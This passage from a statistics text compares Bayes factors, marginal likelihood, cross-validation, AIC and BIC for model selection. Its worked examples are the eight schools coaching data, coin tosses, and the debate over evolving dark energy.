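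To compare the models, suppose instead that the priors are normal with mean zero. In the no-pooling model, each school's effect has an independent prior with standard deviation s. In the complete-pooling model, the common effect has the same prior. The results are then normal under both models, so the marginal likelihoods have exact formulas.

| Prior standard deviation s | Log marginal likelihood, no pooling | Log marginal likelihood, complete pooling | Bayes factor for complete pooling |
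|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −31.98 | −30.90 | 2.9 |
| 25 points | −34.87 | −31.55 | 28 |
| 100 points | −44.33 | −32.88 | 94,000 |

The data and likelihoods are the same in every row, so changing the prior alone moves the evidence for a common effect from slight to overwhelming.

The Occam factors explain the pattern. Once a prior is much wider than the standard errors, making it ten times wider divides each parameter's Occam factor by ten. The no-pooling model has eight such factors and complete pooling has one, so the Bayes factor in favor of complete pooling rises by a factor of about 10⁷. With s = 1,000 points, it is roughly 820 billion.

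Such a change has little effect on forecasts. Under no pooling, the posterior mean for School A is 27.4 points with s = 100 and 28.0 with s = 1,000. An analyst who cares only about the estimates can reasonably choose a very wide prior so that it has little influence on them. But if the same analyst then computes a Bayes factor, the prior width, chosen without much care, determines the result.

### Lindley's paradox

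A wide prior can make the Bayes factor support a hypothesis that a classical significance test rejects on the same data, as the British statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out in 1957. Suppose that however many times we toss a coin, its share of heads is two standard deviations above one half. A classical test then always gives a significance level of about 5%.

| Tosses | Heads | Share of heads | Bayes factor for the fair coin, flat prior |
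|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 51% | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 50.1% | 108 |

After a million tosses, the fair coin's forecast of 50% is off by a tenth of a percentage point. A flat prior puts only about one part in 500 of its probability on chances within a tenth of a point of the observed share. Most of the weight in the average therefore goes to values such as 30% or 80%, which the tosses have all but ruled out, so the fair coin fits the data better than the average does.

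A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the coin were fair, whereas a Bayes factor compares the fair coin with a particular alternative. A flat prior is a strange alternative for a coin that looks so nearly fair. If the prior for the chance of heads is a normal curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the million tosses favour a bias by a factor of 2.2. AIC also favours estimating the bias, since doing so raises the log score by 2, which exceeds the penalty of 1.

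The same reversal occurs in the real data from the eight schools. Suppose we assume that coaching has the same effect in every school and test whether that effect is zero. The pooled estimate is 7.7 points, 1.9 standard errors above zero. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points for the common effect, the Bayes factor favours a real effect by a factor of 1.7. With 25 points it favours no effect by a factor of 1.1, and with 100 by a factor of 4.2. The estimated effect changes much less, from 6.6 points with the narrowest of these priors to 7.7 with the widest, so two analysts could agree closely on the size of the effect but disagree about whether there is one.

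### Cross-validation with every training size

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, give an identity that shows where this sensitivity comes from. *Leave-p-out* cross-validation generalises leave-one-out. The analyst removes p data points, forecasts each of them from the rest, and averages the log scores over every possible choice of p points. Write S(p) for this average score per point. Then

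log p(y) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

The proof uses the one-step-ahead reading. The total is the same for every order of the data, so it equals its average over all orders. In that average, the score of the fourth forecast, for example, is averaged over every possible set of three earlier points and every possible next point. This is cross-validation with three points for training and n − 3 left out. The other positions correspond to the other training sizes.

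For the coin, S(10) is the average log score of a forecast made with no training tosses, which is −0.693. With one training toss the average is −0.729, and with nine it is −0.706, which is the leave-one-out total of −7.06 divided by ten. The ten averages sum to −7.19.

Fong and Holmes also prove that the log score is the only scoring rule whose total over the forecasts does not depend on the order of the data when that order carries no information.

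The identity makes the marginal likelihood seem easier to understand but less attractive as a guide to forecasting. Leave-one-out uses only S(1), the score of a model trained on nearly all the data. The marginal likelihood gives the same weight to S(n), the score of a model trained on no data. The tenth of the terms with the least training data come from models trained, on average, on less than 5% of the data. These early forecasts depend heavily on the prior, and a wide enough prior can make them arbitrarily bad.

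Fong and Holmes simulated 100 readings around a straight line with a noise variance of 1 to see how much the early terms matter. They compared a constant, a straight line and a parabola, and varied only the prior variance of the slope and quadratic coefficients. The table also gives a version of the score that leaves out the early terms by starting after training on ten points. They rescaled this version to 100 points.

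| Model | Marginal likelihood, prior variance 1 | Marginal likelihood, prior variance 10,000 | Score after training, prior variance 1 | Score after training, prior variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.8 | −158.8 | −153.8 | −153.8 |
| Straight line | −156.3 | −160.8 | −150.8 | −150.9 |
| Parabola | −157.8 | −166.9 | −151.9 | −152.3 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood wrongly selects the constant. The score after training selects the straight line with either prior and barely changes between the two.

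### When a high marginal likelihood forecasts badly

Lotfi and colleagues take the criticism further and argue against using the marginal likelihood to predict how well a model will do once trained. They don't consider its sensitivity to the prior a defect, because it is meant to measure how probable the data were under the prior. That makes it suitable for testing a theory such as general relativity as it stood before the data, but choosing a forecasting model requires judging how it performs after learning from the data.

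Models with the same marginal likelihood can differ in how well they predict new data. In the coin example, the fair coin and the saturated model with ten flat priors have identical marginal likelihoods. But after the ten tosses, the saturated model assigns probability 2/3 to each position repeating its result. If the coin is fair, the saturated model's expected log score on ten new tosses is −7.52, against −6.93 for the fair coin.

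Lotfi and colleagues' clearest example is a simulated curve made of waves of nine different frequencies, with 100 noisy readings. They compared a model containing all nine frequencies with one containing only the lowest three. The nine-frequency model traced the curve well and the three-frequency model was visibly too simple, but the marginal likelihood favoured the simpler model by about 25 log-score units. Splitting the total into scores for one-step-ahead forecasts showed that the larger model forecast better from about the 50th reading on. Its early forecasts had scored so much worse, however, that its total did not catch up until the 297th reading.

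The prior was at fault as well as the criterion. Both models gave every wave the same prior spread, although the higher frequencies were much weaker in the simulation. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that matched the simulation, it forecast well from the start and also had the higher marginal likelihood. A defender can reply that the criterion correctly reflected a bad prior, but that does not help someone who wants the best forecasts from 100 readings and does not know the right prior.

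Their evidence from neural networks is harder to interpret. They compared 25 image-recognition networks of different depths and widths on two standard sets of small labelled photographs. With a tight prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images. As the prior widened, this correlation became increasingly negative, while accuracy hardly changed. But nobody can compute the exact integral for such networks, so they used Laplace estimates, which heavily penalise the number of parameters. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the Laplace approximation to choose between networks with a loose prior, but weaker evidence about the marginal likelihood itself.

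An analyst can also overfit the marginal likelihood. In the coin example, someone could look at the seven heads and then propose a prior concentrated on 0.7. Because this prior puts almost no weight on values that fit poorly, the model's marginal likelihood is 2.3 times the fair coin's. The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting only if the analyst fixes the priors before seeing the data. In practice, many analysts tune settings of the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, used the marginal likelihood to compare smoothing rules for noisy curves, and the method has worked well for *Gaussian processes*, flexible curve-fitting models with few settings. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the central curve of a Gaussian process and tuned the network in this way. The fitted model followed the training data closely but was wrong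 and overconfident outside their range.

As shown earlier, the log marginal likelihood is exactly the average fit of single draws from the posterior, minus the posterior's distance from the prior. Another objection, from Lotfi and colleagues, is that it therefore leaves out the gain from averaging the forecasts of very different draws, which can improve a prediction a great deal.

### Defences from generalisation bounds

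*PAC-Bayes* bounds provide a theoretical argument for the marginal likelihood. These theorems limit, with a stated probability, how badly a parameter value drawn from the posterior will do on average on new data. The guarantee weakens as the posterior moves away from the prior. A 2016 paper by Pascal Germain and colleagues showed that for some kinds of loss the bound depends on the data only through the marginal likelihood, and a higher value gives a stronger guarantee. *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* (Fortuin, 2026), a set of workshop slides, presents this as one of three views of the marginal likelihood; another is data compression. In deep learning theory, *Position* (2025) argues that many measures of how well a network will generalise are fragile because they change greatly with details of the training procedure. It contrasts them with a bound based on the marginal likelihood of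 functions rather than of individual weights.

Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorems but think they give only limited support for selecting models by marginal likelihood. The bounds hold for a prior fixed in advance. If an analyst compares several models and keeps the best, the guarantee has to weaken to cover all of them, and if the analyst tunes a continuous setting, it has to cover infinitely many models and disappears. When the bounds are weak, they don't guarantee that any of the models will forecast well, and they can't show which will forecast better. In deep learning, larger networks usually generalise better even though their bounds are looser. The bounds do support using the marginal likelihood to compare a few models whose priors the analyst chose before seeing the data.

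### Limiting the influence of the prior

The most direct remedy is to train on part of the data before scoring. Fong and Holmes suggest leaving the first 10% or 50% of the points out of the score and averaging over many random choices of which points come first. Using 332 medical records from a standard diabetes dataset, they tested whether family history improves a forecast based on blood sugar and blood pressure. With one prior, the marginal likelihood favoured including family history by 1.07 units. With ten times the prior variance, it favoured leaving family history out by 0.05, although the two priors gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. After training on 10% of the points, the score favoured including family history under both priors, by 1.50 with the original and 1.36 with the wider one.

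Lotfi and colleagues call their version of this score the *conditional marginal likelihood*. Using it, they selected the right model for their wave data. In their tests with neural networks, it agreed with accuracy on new images for both tight and loose priors, except for some large, overconfident networks. An analyst can still overfit with this score by tuning a model to the held-out part.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the conditional score can fail for the same reason as the full one, since both add up the scores of forecasts made with different amounts of training data. If one model learns quickly but ends up further from the truth than a slower learner, the total can favour the fast learner when data are scarce, which in Kirsch's account can still mean a lot of data. Leave-one-out is a better choice for an analyst who wants to know how the fully trained model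 will do.

Training first does not help with the eight schools. After training on four schools, the no-pooling model still forecasts the other four from the prior, so making the prior ten times wider still multiplies the Bayes factor by about 10,000. Early data can replace the prior only if the model shares information across schools, as the hierarchical model does.

Checking the prior against outside knowledge works better here. With a standard deviation of 100 points, about one school in three would have a true coaching effect of more than 100 points up or down, which is a full standard deviation of SAT-V scores. Nobody who knew the test would expect that from a coaching programme. Simulating results from each prior also suggests that this one is too wide. The simulated results have a typical size (root mean square) of about 101 points with s = 100, 28 with s = 25 and 16 with s = 10, compared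 with 13 for the actual results. The Bayes factor of 94,000 therefore comes from a prior that no one would have taken seriously. The comparison with the actual results should serve only as a warning, though, because an analyst who adjusts the prior until it matches them is fitting the data a second time.

The same formula can express different hypotheses, and outside knowledge can point to a different prior for each. In Fowlie's example, the cubic term lets the acceleration change as the object falls. If the term represents a change in the strength of gravity, it must be tiny, and with a suitably narrow prior the four measurements do not favour either law. If the object is a fluttering sheet of paper, a large cubic term is reasonable, and a wide prior then counts against the cubic law when the data show no such term.

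When outside knowledge leaves a range of reasonable priors, the analyst can report the Bayes factor across the whole range, as Fowlie does in a graph. For the eight schools, the Bayes factor favours a common effect over eight separate ones under every prior in the table, but its size depends on the prior and lies somewhere between 3 and 28 over a plausible range of 10 to 25 points. On whether coaching has any effect, the factor runs from 1.7 in favour to 1.1 against over the same range, so the eight results do not settle the question.

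## Choosing a penalty: accurate prediction or the true model

The methods described so far often agree on small datasets and disagree on large ones. The table compares two models of a coin, one that estimates the chance of heads and one that assumes the coin is fair. Each advantage is the first model's score minus the second's, so a positive number favours the first. The last column uses a new dataset of 540 heads in 1,000 tosses, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the 500 expected from a fair coin.

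| Method | Score, 7 heads in 10 | Advantage, 7 heads in 10 | Advantage, 540 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −7.11 | −0.18 | +2.20 |
| WAIC | −7.05 | −0.12 | +2.20 |
| Leave-one-out | −7.06 | −0.13 | +2.20 |
| Marginal likelihood | −7.19 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| BIC | −7.26 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

With ten tosses, every method slightly favours the fair coin. With 1,000 tosses, AIC, WAIC and leave-one-out clearly favour the model that estimates the chance of heads, while the marginal likelihood is almost neutral and BIC still slightly favours the fair coin.

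The criteria split by purpose rather than by whether they are classical or Bayesian. AIC, WAIC and leave-one-out scores are meant for accurate forecasting, while the marginal likelihood and BIC are meant for identifying the true model. WAIC and the leave-one-out scores here use the same flat prior as the marginal likelihood, yet they agree with AIC, which uses no prior. BIC needs only a maximum-likelihood fit, yet it agrees with the marginal likelihood.

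### One extra parameter

The simplest choice is whether to add one parameter. In large samples, adding it lowers the deviance by about z², where z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. AIC includes the parameter if z² is above 2, so the estimate must be more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. BIC includes it if z² is above log n, where n is the number of data points, so the estimate must be more than 2.15 standard errors from zero when n is 100 and 2.63 when n is 1,000.

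If an extra parameter is useless, AIC still keeps it by chance 15.7% of the time, however large the sample. BIC keeps it 3.2% of the time with 100 data points and 0.9% with 1,000.

Omitting a real effect of δ standard errors also loses δ²/2 log-score units on a new dataset of the same size. Estimating it loses ½ on average, whatever its size, so including the parameter improves prediction when the true effect is larger than one standard error. For an effect of two standard errors, omitting it loses 2 units and estimating it loses only ½, but BIC with 1,000 data points omits it about three times in four.

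The next table gives the inclusion rates with 1,000 data points and the average loss on new data relative to a forecaster who knows the true value.

| True effect, in standard errors | AIC includes it | BIC includes it | Average loss with AIC | Average loss with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 34.7% | 5.2% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 0.82 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 94.4% | 64.5% | 0.64 | 1.85 |
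| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

BIC forecasts better when the effect is absent or tiny, and AIC forecasts better when it is moderate. For large effects, the two rules nearly always select the same model. Forster (2002) concludes more generally in *The new science of simplicity* that no criterion is best in all conditions and that the analyst usually does not know which condition applies.

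For a coin that lands heads 54% of the time, it takes about 160 tosses before estimating the bias predicts better on average than assuming the coin is fair. AIC has an even chance of choosing the model with the estimated bias at about 310 tosses, and BIC at about 1,100.

### Consistency and efficiency

A method is *consistent* if its chance of picking the true model approaches one as data accumulate. When the true model is among a fixed list of well-behaved candidates, a penalty achieves this if it grows without limit but more slowly than the sample size n. The growing penalty eventually excludes every useless parameter. Real effects are still included because the fit they add grows faster than the penalty, in proportion to n. BIC's penalty of ½ log n per parameter meets both conditions. AIC's penalty is a constant 1 per parameter, so AIC is not consistent.

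Suppose the candidates are the true model and a long series of larger ones, each with one more useless parameter than the last. Ritei Shibata showed in 1976 that, in large samples, AIC picks the true model about 71% of the time and a larger one otherwise. With 1,000 data points, BIC picks the true model about 99% of the time.

Leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC. Jun Shao proved in 1993 that cross-validation for linear models is consistent only if, as the dataset grows, the number of points used for fitting also grows but their share of the data shrinks to zero. One such rule fits the model to n^¾ points, which for 1,000 readings means fitting to 178 and predicting the other 822. Shao simulated 40 readings with five candidate terms. When only two of the terms mattered, leave-one-out found the right model about half the time, while fitting to 15 readings and predicting 25 found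 it more than 90% of the time. Models fitted to so few points forecast less accurately, but the loss is greater for models with useless parameters, which makes them easier to spot.

A method is *efficient* if, as the amount of data grows, the model it picks predicts about as well as the best candidate. Shibata proved around 1980 that AIC is efficient when the list of candidates lengthens slowly as data accumulate and the truth is too complicated for any candidate to match exactly, such as a curve that needs infinitely many terms.

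BIC is not efficient in that setting. Suppose that with 1,000 readings, the first term of a curve has an effect of 20 standard errors, the second 10, the third 6.7, and the j-th 20/j. Terms up to about the twentieth are worth including. On average, AIC's score peaks there, while BIC's peaks at eight terms. The eight-term model loses 27.5 log-score units, 39% more than the 19.8 lost by the best model. With a million readings from the same curve, the best model has about 632 terms and BIC's has 176, and BIC's model loses 93% more than the best one.

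### Why no method has both strengths

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no penalty can have the full strengths of both BIC and AIC, even one that adapts to the data by behaving like BIC when the truth is simple and like AIC when it is not. Yang's theorem covers regression with normal noise, where any consistent way of choosing between models must have a worst-case loss that exceeds the best achievable rate by a factor that grows without limit as the sample size increases. Yang also proved that averaging the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, does not avoid the problem.

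When the choice is whether to include a single extra parameter, a consistent rule must keep raising its threshold as the sample grows, so at every sample size some effects are large enough to matter for prediction but too small to pass. In this case, the average loss from using AIC never exceeds about 0.83 at any effect size or sample size. The largest average loss from using BIC is 1.98 with 1,000 data points and 3.86 with a million.

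The worst-case effect is different at each sample size, shrinking as data accumulate so that it stays just below the threshold. If an effect has one fixed size, BIC eventually includes it and the extra loss disappears. Adaptive methods can therefore match BIC for a fixed simple truth and AIC for a fixed complicated truth. Yang's theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all effects at once at a given sample size, the kind relevant to an analyst who has one dataset and doesn't know how large the effect is.

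In 1979 Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn proposed a compromise for choosing how many earlier values to use in an autoregression. On the log-score scale, their penalty is log log n per parameter, which is 1.53 with 100 data points, 1.93 with 1,000 and 2.63 with a million. A slightly larger multiple of log log n is about the slowest-growing penalty that makes a method settle permanently on the true model. With 1,000 data points, the rule includes a useless parameter 4.9% of the time. It falls short of efficiency by only a very small factor. Many authors cite the rule, but few use it. Because log log n changes so slowly, the constant that multiplies it matters more in practice than the formula.

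### Whether the truth is among the candidates

Consistency is valuable only if one of the candidate models is true, and many statisticians doubt that one ever is. No real coin has a chance of heads of exactly one half, and no real economy follows a six-term regression. On this view, the useful question is which model predicts best with the data available.

Defenders of BIC reply that when every candidate is false, BIC still has a definite target in large samples, the smallest of the candidates closest to the truth. They add that some simple models may be exactly true. For example, a drug may have no effect on a disease, or a law of physics may fix a quantity at a precise value. In such cases, including a useless parameter worsens forecasts slightly and also means reporting a false discovery.

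Simulations can't settle which view suits real data, because whoever writes the simulation decides whether the true model is among the candidates. For example, in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos (2025) simulated systems driven by noise, including a predator-prey model and a model of chemical reactions spreading in space, and tried to recover their equations from a large library of possible terms. A penalty that grows with the size of the library beat AIC, BIC and cross-validation at finding the exact equations and at prediction.

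Such a test favours strict penalties, because the true equations have few terms and most terms in the library are useless. With 1,000 data points and 100 useless terms whose estimates are independent, AIC selects about 16 of the useless terms, which lowers the log score by 29 units. BIC selects about one, which lowers it by 4. The loss depends on the number of candidate terms as well as the penalty.

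### Does dark energy change over time?

Cosmologists are now arguing over a case in which the simple model could be exactly true. In 1998 two teams found, from the brightness of exploding stars called supernovae, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this to *dark energy*. In the standard model, known as ΛCDM, dark energy is a cosmological constant, whose density never changes. The ratio of its pressure to its energy density, written w, is then exactly −1. The main rival lets w drift:

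w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Setting w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0 gives back ΛCDM, so the rival has two extra parameters and cannot fit worse.

Cosmologists measure fit by chi-square, which here is the deviance up to a constant. AIC accepts two extra parameters if chi-square falls by more than 4. BIC requires a fall of 2 log n, which is about 14 to 18 for n between 1,100 and 8,000 data points. As with the eight schools, it is unclear what n should count. The Union3 catalogue summarizes about 2,000 supernovae as 22 averages. If n counts those averages and 13 galaxy measurements, BIC requires a fall of only about 7.

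The current dispute began with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and DESI uses this distance as a ruler to trace the universe's expansion. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined DESI's measurements with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe, and with each of three supernova catalogues. It used flat priors, with w₀ between −3 and 1, wₐ between −3 and 2, and their sum below zero. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2026) then computed Bayes factors using the same ranges for w₀ and wₐ. In the table, positive log Bayes factors favour evolving dark energy.

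| Data combined with DESI and the CMB | Fall in chi-square | Significance | Fall in DIC | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supernovae | 12.5 | 3.1σ | 8.7 | −0.57 |
| Pantheon+ | 10.7 | 2.8σ | 6.8 | −1.70 |
| Union3 | 17.4 | 3.8σ | 13.5 | +1.37 |
| DES five-year sample | 21.0 | 4.2σ | 17.2 | +3.32 |

The significance comes from a likelihood-ratio test. If dark energy were constant, chi-square would fall by 21.0 or more by chance about once in 36,000 tries. A normal variable lands at least 4.2 standard deviations from its mean about as often.

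In every row, the fall in DIC is nearly the fall in chi-square minus 4, which is AIC's penalty, so both predictive criteria favour evolving dark energy in all four combinations. BIC requires chi-square to fall by 14 to 18. It rejects evolving dark energy without supernovae and with Pantheon+, accepts it with the DES sample, and gives a result for Union3 that depends on the data count. The Bayes factors follow the same pattern as BIC. DIC and the Bayes factor are both Bayesian, so this disagreement too has more to do with goals than with schools of statistics.

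In the first row, the best-fitting evolving model makes the data about 520 times as probable as ΛCDM does. The penalty from averaging over the prior divides this ratio by about 900, so the Bayes factor is 1.8 in favour of ΛCDM, another case of Lindley's paradox.

### Replies to the Bayes factors

No theory sets the width of those priors. The DESI collaboration defends its wide ranges as a minimal empirical choice, but notes that any Bayes factor depends on them. Karim, Speagle and Hložek (2026), in *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives $w_0w_a$ Tension*, measured this dependence. Using DESI, the CMB and Pantheon+, they found a log Bayes factor of 2.36 in favour of ΛCDM with wide priors and 0.92 in favour of evolving dark energy with narrow ones. The parameter estimates were indistinguishable. The narrow priors allow an area of w₀ and wₐ about 14 times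 smaller, which by itself would account for 2.65 of the 3.28-unit shift in the log Bayes factor. Karim and colleagues chose the narrow ranges after looking at the data, so the result with them is not fair evidence for evolving dark energy, but it does show that the sign of the log Bayes factor depends on a conventional choice of prior width.

As with coaching in the eight schools, the dispute is only about whether the effect is real, not about the parameter estimates. Herold and Karwal (2025), in *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy*, found that classical and Bayesian estimates of w₀ and wₐ differ by at most 0.2 standard errors, with error bars within 8% of each other.

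Karim and colleagues also scored the two models on held-out data. They divided the measurements by redshift, which indicates how long ago the light set out, and left out one block of galaxies and supernovae at a time but always kept the CMB. Evolving dark energy predicted the missing blocks better by 0.46 log-score units with Pantheon+, 3.83 with Union3 and 6.37 with the DES sample. Widening the priors changed the Pantheon+ figure by only 0.02.

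With only the galaxy measurements held out, nearly all the advantage of evolving dark energy came from one of seven blocks, at redshift 0.706. Without that block, the two models predicted about equally well. A second block also favoured evolving dark energy, but others cancelled its contribution. Seven blocks are too few to show whether the important one reflects a real change in dark energy or an unlucky measurement. In the DES sample, the preference for evolving dark energy came mostly from nearby supernovae, which raised suspicions about how astronomers had calibrated their brightness.

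### The effect of recalibration

The DES team has since revised that calibration. In Karim and colleagues' analysis, the revision reduced the fall in chi-square from 19.4 to 12.2 and the predictive advantage from 6.37 to 2.75, though the 2.75 is uncertain because importance sampling was unreliable for the nearest supernovae. Ong and colleagues' log Bayes factor went from +3.32 to −0.30, and they conclude that most of the Bayesian support for evolving dark energy came from a conflict between DESI and the old DES calibration.

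This correction changed the Bayes factor by a factor of about 37, so for the DES sample the data mattered as much as the penalty. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) shows that a 2% error in the brightness of supernovae at redshift 0.5 relative to nearby ones could shift the estimate of w₀ by 0.09 with wₐ held fixed.

In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined Pantheon+ with the DES data to form the largest supernova sample so far, and analysed all 2,884 supernovae consistently. With the CMB and galaxy data, they estimate w₀ at −0.86 and wₐ at −0.60. At the maximum likelihood, chi-square falls by 12.4, or 3.1σ, and the log Bayes factor is 0.44 in favour of evolving dark energy, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

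AIC favours evolving dark energy here by 8.4 on the deviance scale. With n equal to the number of supernovae, BIC favours ΛCDM by 3.5, which would imply odds of about 6 to 1 for ΛCDM. BIC and the computed Bayes factor have the same goal but favour different models because BIC's implicit prior is much wider in wₐ, with a standard deviation of about 10, while Camilleri and colleagues restrict wₐ to between −3 and 2.

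Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, two of the three supernova samples now give less than 3σ. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds less than 2σ if free electrons scattered more of the CMB's light than the standard estimate allows. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misjudged error bars could explain the 3 to 4σ preference, and found that the preference survived. In November the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told the journalist Govert Schilling, for *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

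More data should make the criteria agree if measurement errors are small. If dark energy really changes as Camilleri and colleagues estimate, doubling the data would raise the expected fall in chi-square from 12.4 to about 23, while the fall BIC requires would rise only from 15.9 to 17.3. If dark energy is constant, the average fall would stay at 2. But a calibration error that does not shrink with more supernovae would also increase the fall in chi-square, and we could not use a complexity penalty to distinguish that error from a real change in dark energy.

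## Judging a difference between scores

On the eight schools data, leave-one-out cross-validation favored complete pooling over the hierarchical model by 0.8 units. On the Pantheon+ supernovae, evolving dark energy predicted held-out data 0.46 units better than ΛCDM. Another sample of the same size might have reversed either result. To judge such a difference, an analyst needs to know how much it varies from sample to sample and how many models were compared.

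### The standard error of a difference

Let dᵢ be one model's leave-one-out score for data point i minus the other's. The models' total scores differ by the sum of the n differences, and the usual estimate of that sum's standard error is

SE = √[ n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

where d̄ is the average difference. The eight schools can show whether coaching has any effect at all. One model gives every school the same effect, with a flat prior. The other model assumes that the effect is zero.

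| School | Common effect | No effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.66 | −5.37 | +0.71 |
| G | −3.95 | −4.84 | +0.89 |
| H | −3.87 | −4.03 | +0.17 |
| B | −3.31 | −3.54 | +0.23 |
| D | −3.39 | −3.52 | +0.13 |
| F | −3.60 | −3.32 | −0.28 |
| E | −3.82 | −3.12 | −0.69 |
| C | −3.96 | −3.71 | −0.25 |
| Total | −30.56 | −31.46 | +0.89 |

The common-effect model leads by 0.89, with a standard error of 1.48. The two totals have standard errors of 1.18 and 2.22, which would give 2.51 for the difference if the totals were independent. The standard error of 1.48 is smaller because the totals share some variation, such as School A's low score under both models. If the error in the difference is roughly normal, the common-effect model has a 73% probability of predicting better.

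### When the standard error misleads

That 73% is doubtful. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated 2,000 datasets at each of several sizes from 16 to 1,024 readings. They compared regressions with and without one extra predictor and checked the estimated differences against scores on independent data. The standard error was usually too small when the predictor had little or no effect, and when there were few readings.

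The standard error of a score difference is unreliable when two models predict alike. Suppose the larger model has one extra parameter, which is useless, and chance puts its estimate z standard errors from zero. In large samples, leave-one-out estimates that the larger model is better by z²/2 − 1, as AIC does. On new data it is actually worse by z²/2, so its predictions get worse as its estimated advantage grows. The estimated difference is therefore off by z² − 1, while the formula for the standard error gives about |z|. The error exceeds two standard errors about 34% of the time, instead of the 5% that a normal distribution would imply. More data do not help, because none of these quantities depends on the sample size. Sivula and colleagues prove for a simple regression that the distribution of this error stays skewed however large the sample.

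When two models predict about equally well, choosing either one does little harm to prediction. To find out whether the extra parameter is real, an analyst can often learn more from its posterior than from the difference in scores. For the coin with 540 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 2.5 standard errors from one half, but the model that estimates this chance has a leave-one-out advantage of 2.2 units with a standard error of 2.5. By the same large-sample reasoning, an effect has to be about 4.4 standard errors from zero before the difference in scores is two standard errors from zero.

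A small data set can make a comparison unreliable even when the models differ. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari and Bockting (2025) predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. A model with both body mass and the neocortex's share of the brain scores 3.1 units higher than one with body mass alone, with a standard error of 1.1. Taken at face value, these figures make it almost certain that the larger model predicts better. As a precaution, they suggest doubling the standard error, which lowers the probability that the larger model is better to 92%. The posterior intervals for both coefficients exclude zero, so the data contain information about both.

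A badly wrong model can bias the estimated difference in scores as well as its standard error. When Sivula and colleagues shifted a single observation by 20 standard deviations, the estimated difference was too high on average in some cases and too low in others. They advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

### The rule of four units

A common rule of thumb is to distrust the standard error when two leave-one-out scores differ by less than four units. The R package loo, widely used for these comparisons, flags such differences, and also any comparison with fewer than 100 data points. The rule began as a warning that standard errors tend to be too small when the differences are small. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, add two arguments for the number four. If the standard error is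 2, a lead of 4 gives a 98% probability that the leading model is better. If the analyst weights two models by the exponentials of their scores, a lead of 4 gives the leading model a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), which is also 98%.

The rule is a convention, and these arguments support it only loosely. McLatchie and Vehtari chose the standard error of 2 as an illustration. For one extra parameter in a large sample, a lead of 4 has a standard error of about 3.2, so the probability that the leading model predicts better is about 90%. With a lead of 4, the leading model gives each outcome about 27% more probability on average in a dataset of 17 species, but only 0.04% more in one of 10,000 data points. A lead below 4 can reasonably be taken to mean that either model will do for prediction if the dataset is large, but in a small dataset it may only mean that there are too few data to tell which model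 predicts better.

### Searching among many candidates

All of this assumes that the analyst compared two models. Suppose instead that an analyst tries 20 useless predictors one at a time, and that their estimates are independent. AIC accepts each with probability 15.7%, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.843²⁰, or about 97%. With 100 data points, BIC accepts at least one about 48% of the time. The best of the 20 typically has an estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero. AIC then puts the model with that predictor 1.2 units ahead of the model without it, but on new data the larger model would be 2.2 units behind. With 100 useless predictors, the best one passes the four-unit rule about 15% of the time.

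Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, distinguish two consequences of searching a list of models for the best score. *Selection-induced bias* is the exaggeration in the score of the model selected. Even if a method's estimates are right on average for every candidate, the highest one can be too high because a lucky error helped put it on top. *Overfitting in selection* is the predictive loss from choosing a model that predicts worse than another on the list. An estimate that is ten units too high for every model causes no overfitting, because it still ranks them correctly. A noisy estimate may rank them wrongly even if it is right on average.

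One study simulated data with 100 variables, only 15 of which affected the outcome, and 100, 200 or 400 readings. It compared ten ways of choosing variables on 50 datasets of each kind. Most used forward search, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. None found a model that predicted better on average than a weighted average of all the models. Choosing by cross-validation or WAIC could give a model far from the best, because these scores are noisy when data are scarce.

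McLatchie and Vehtari looked for a correction for selection bias that needs little computation. In one simulation, they compared up to 100 models on 100 observations. Each model had one predictor, and only one of the predictors was relevant. The bias was negligible with two models, but with 100 the scores were unsafe to use until the relevant predictor's coefficient reached about 0.3, where it explained 9% of the variance.

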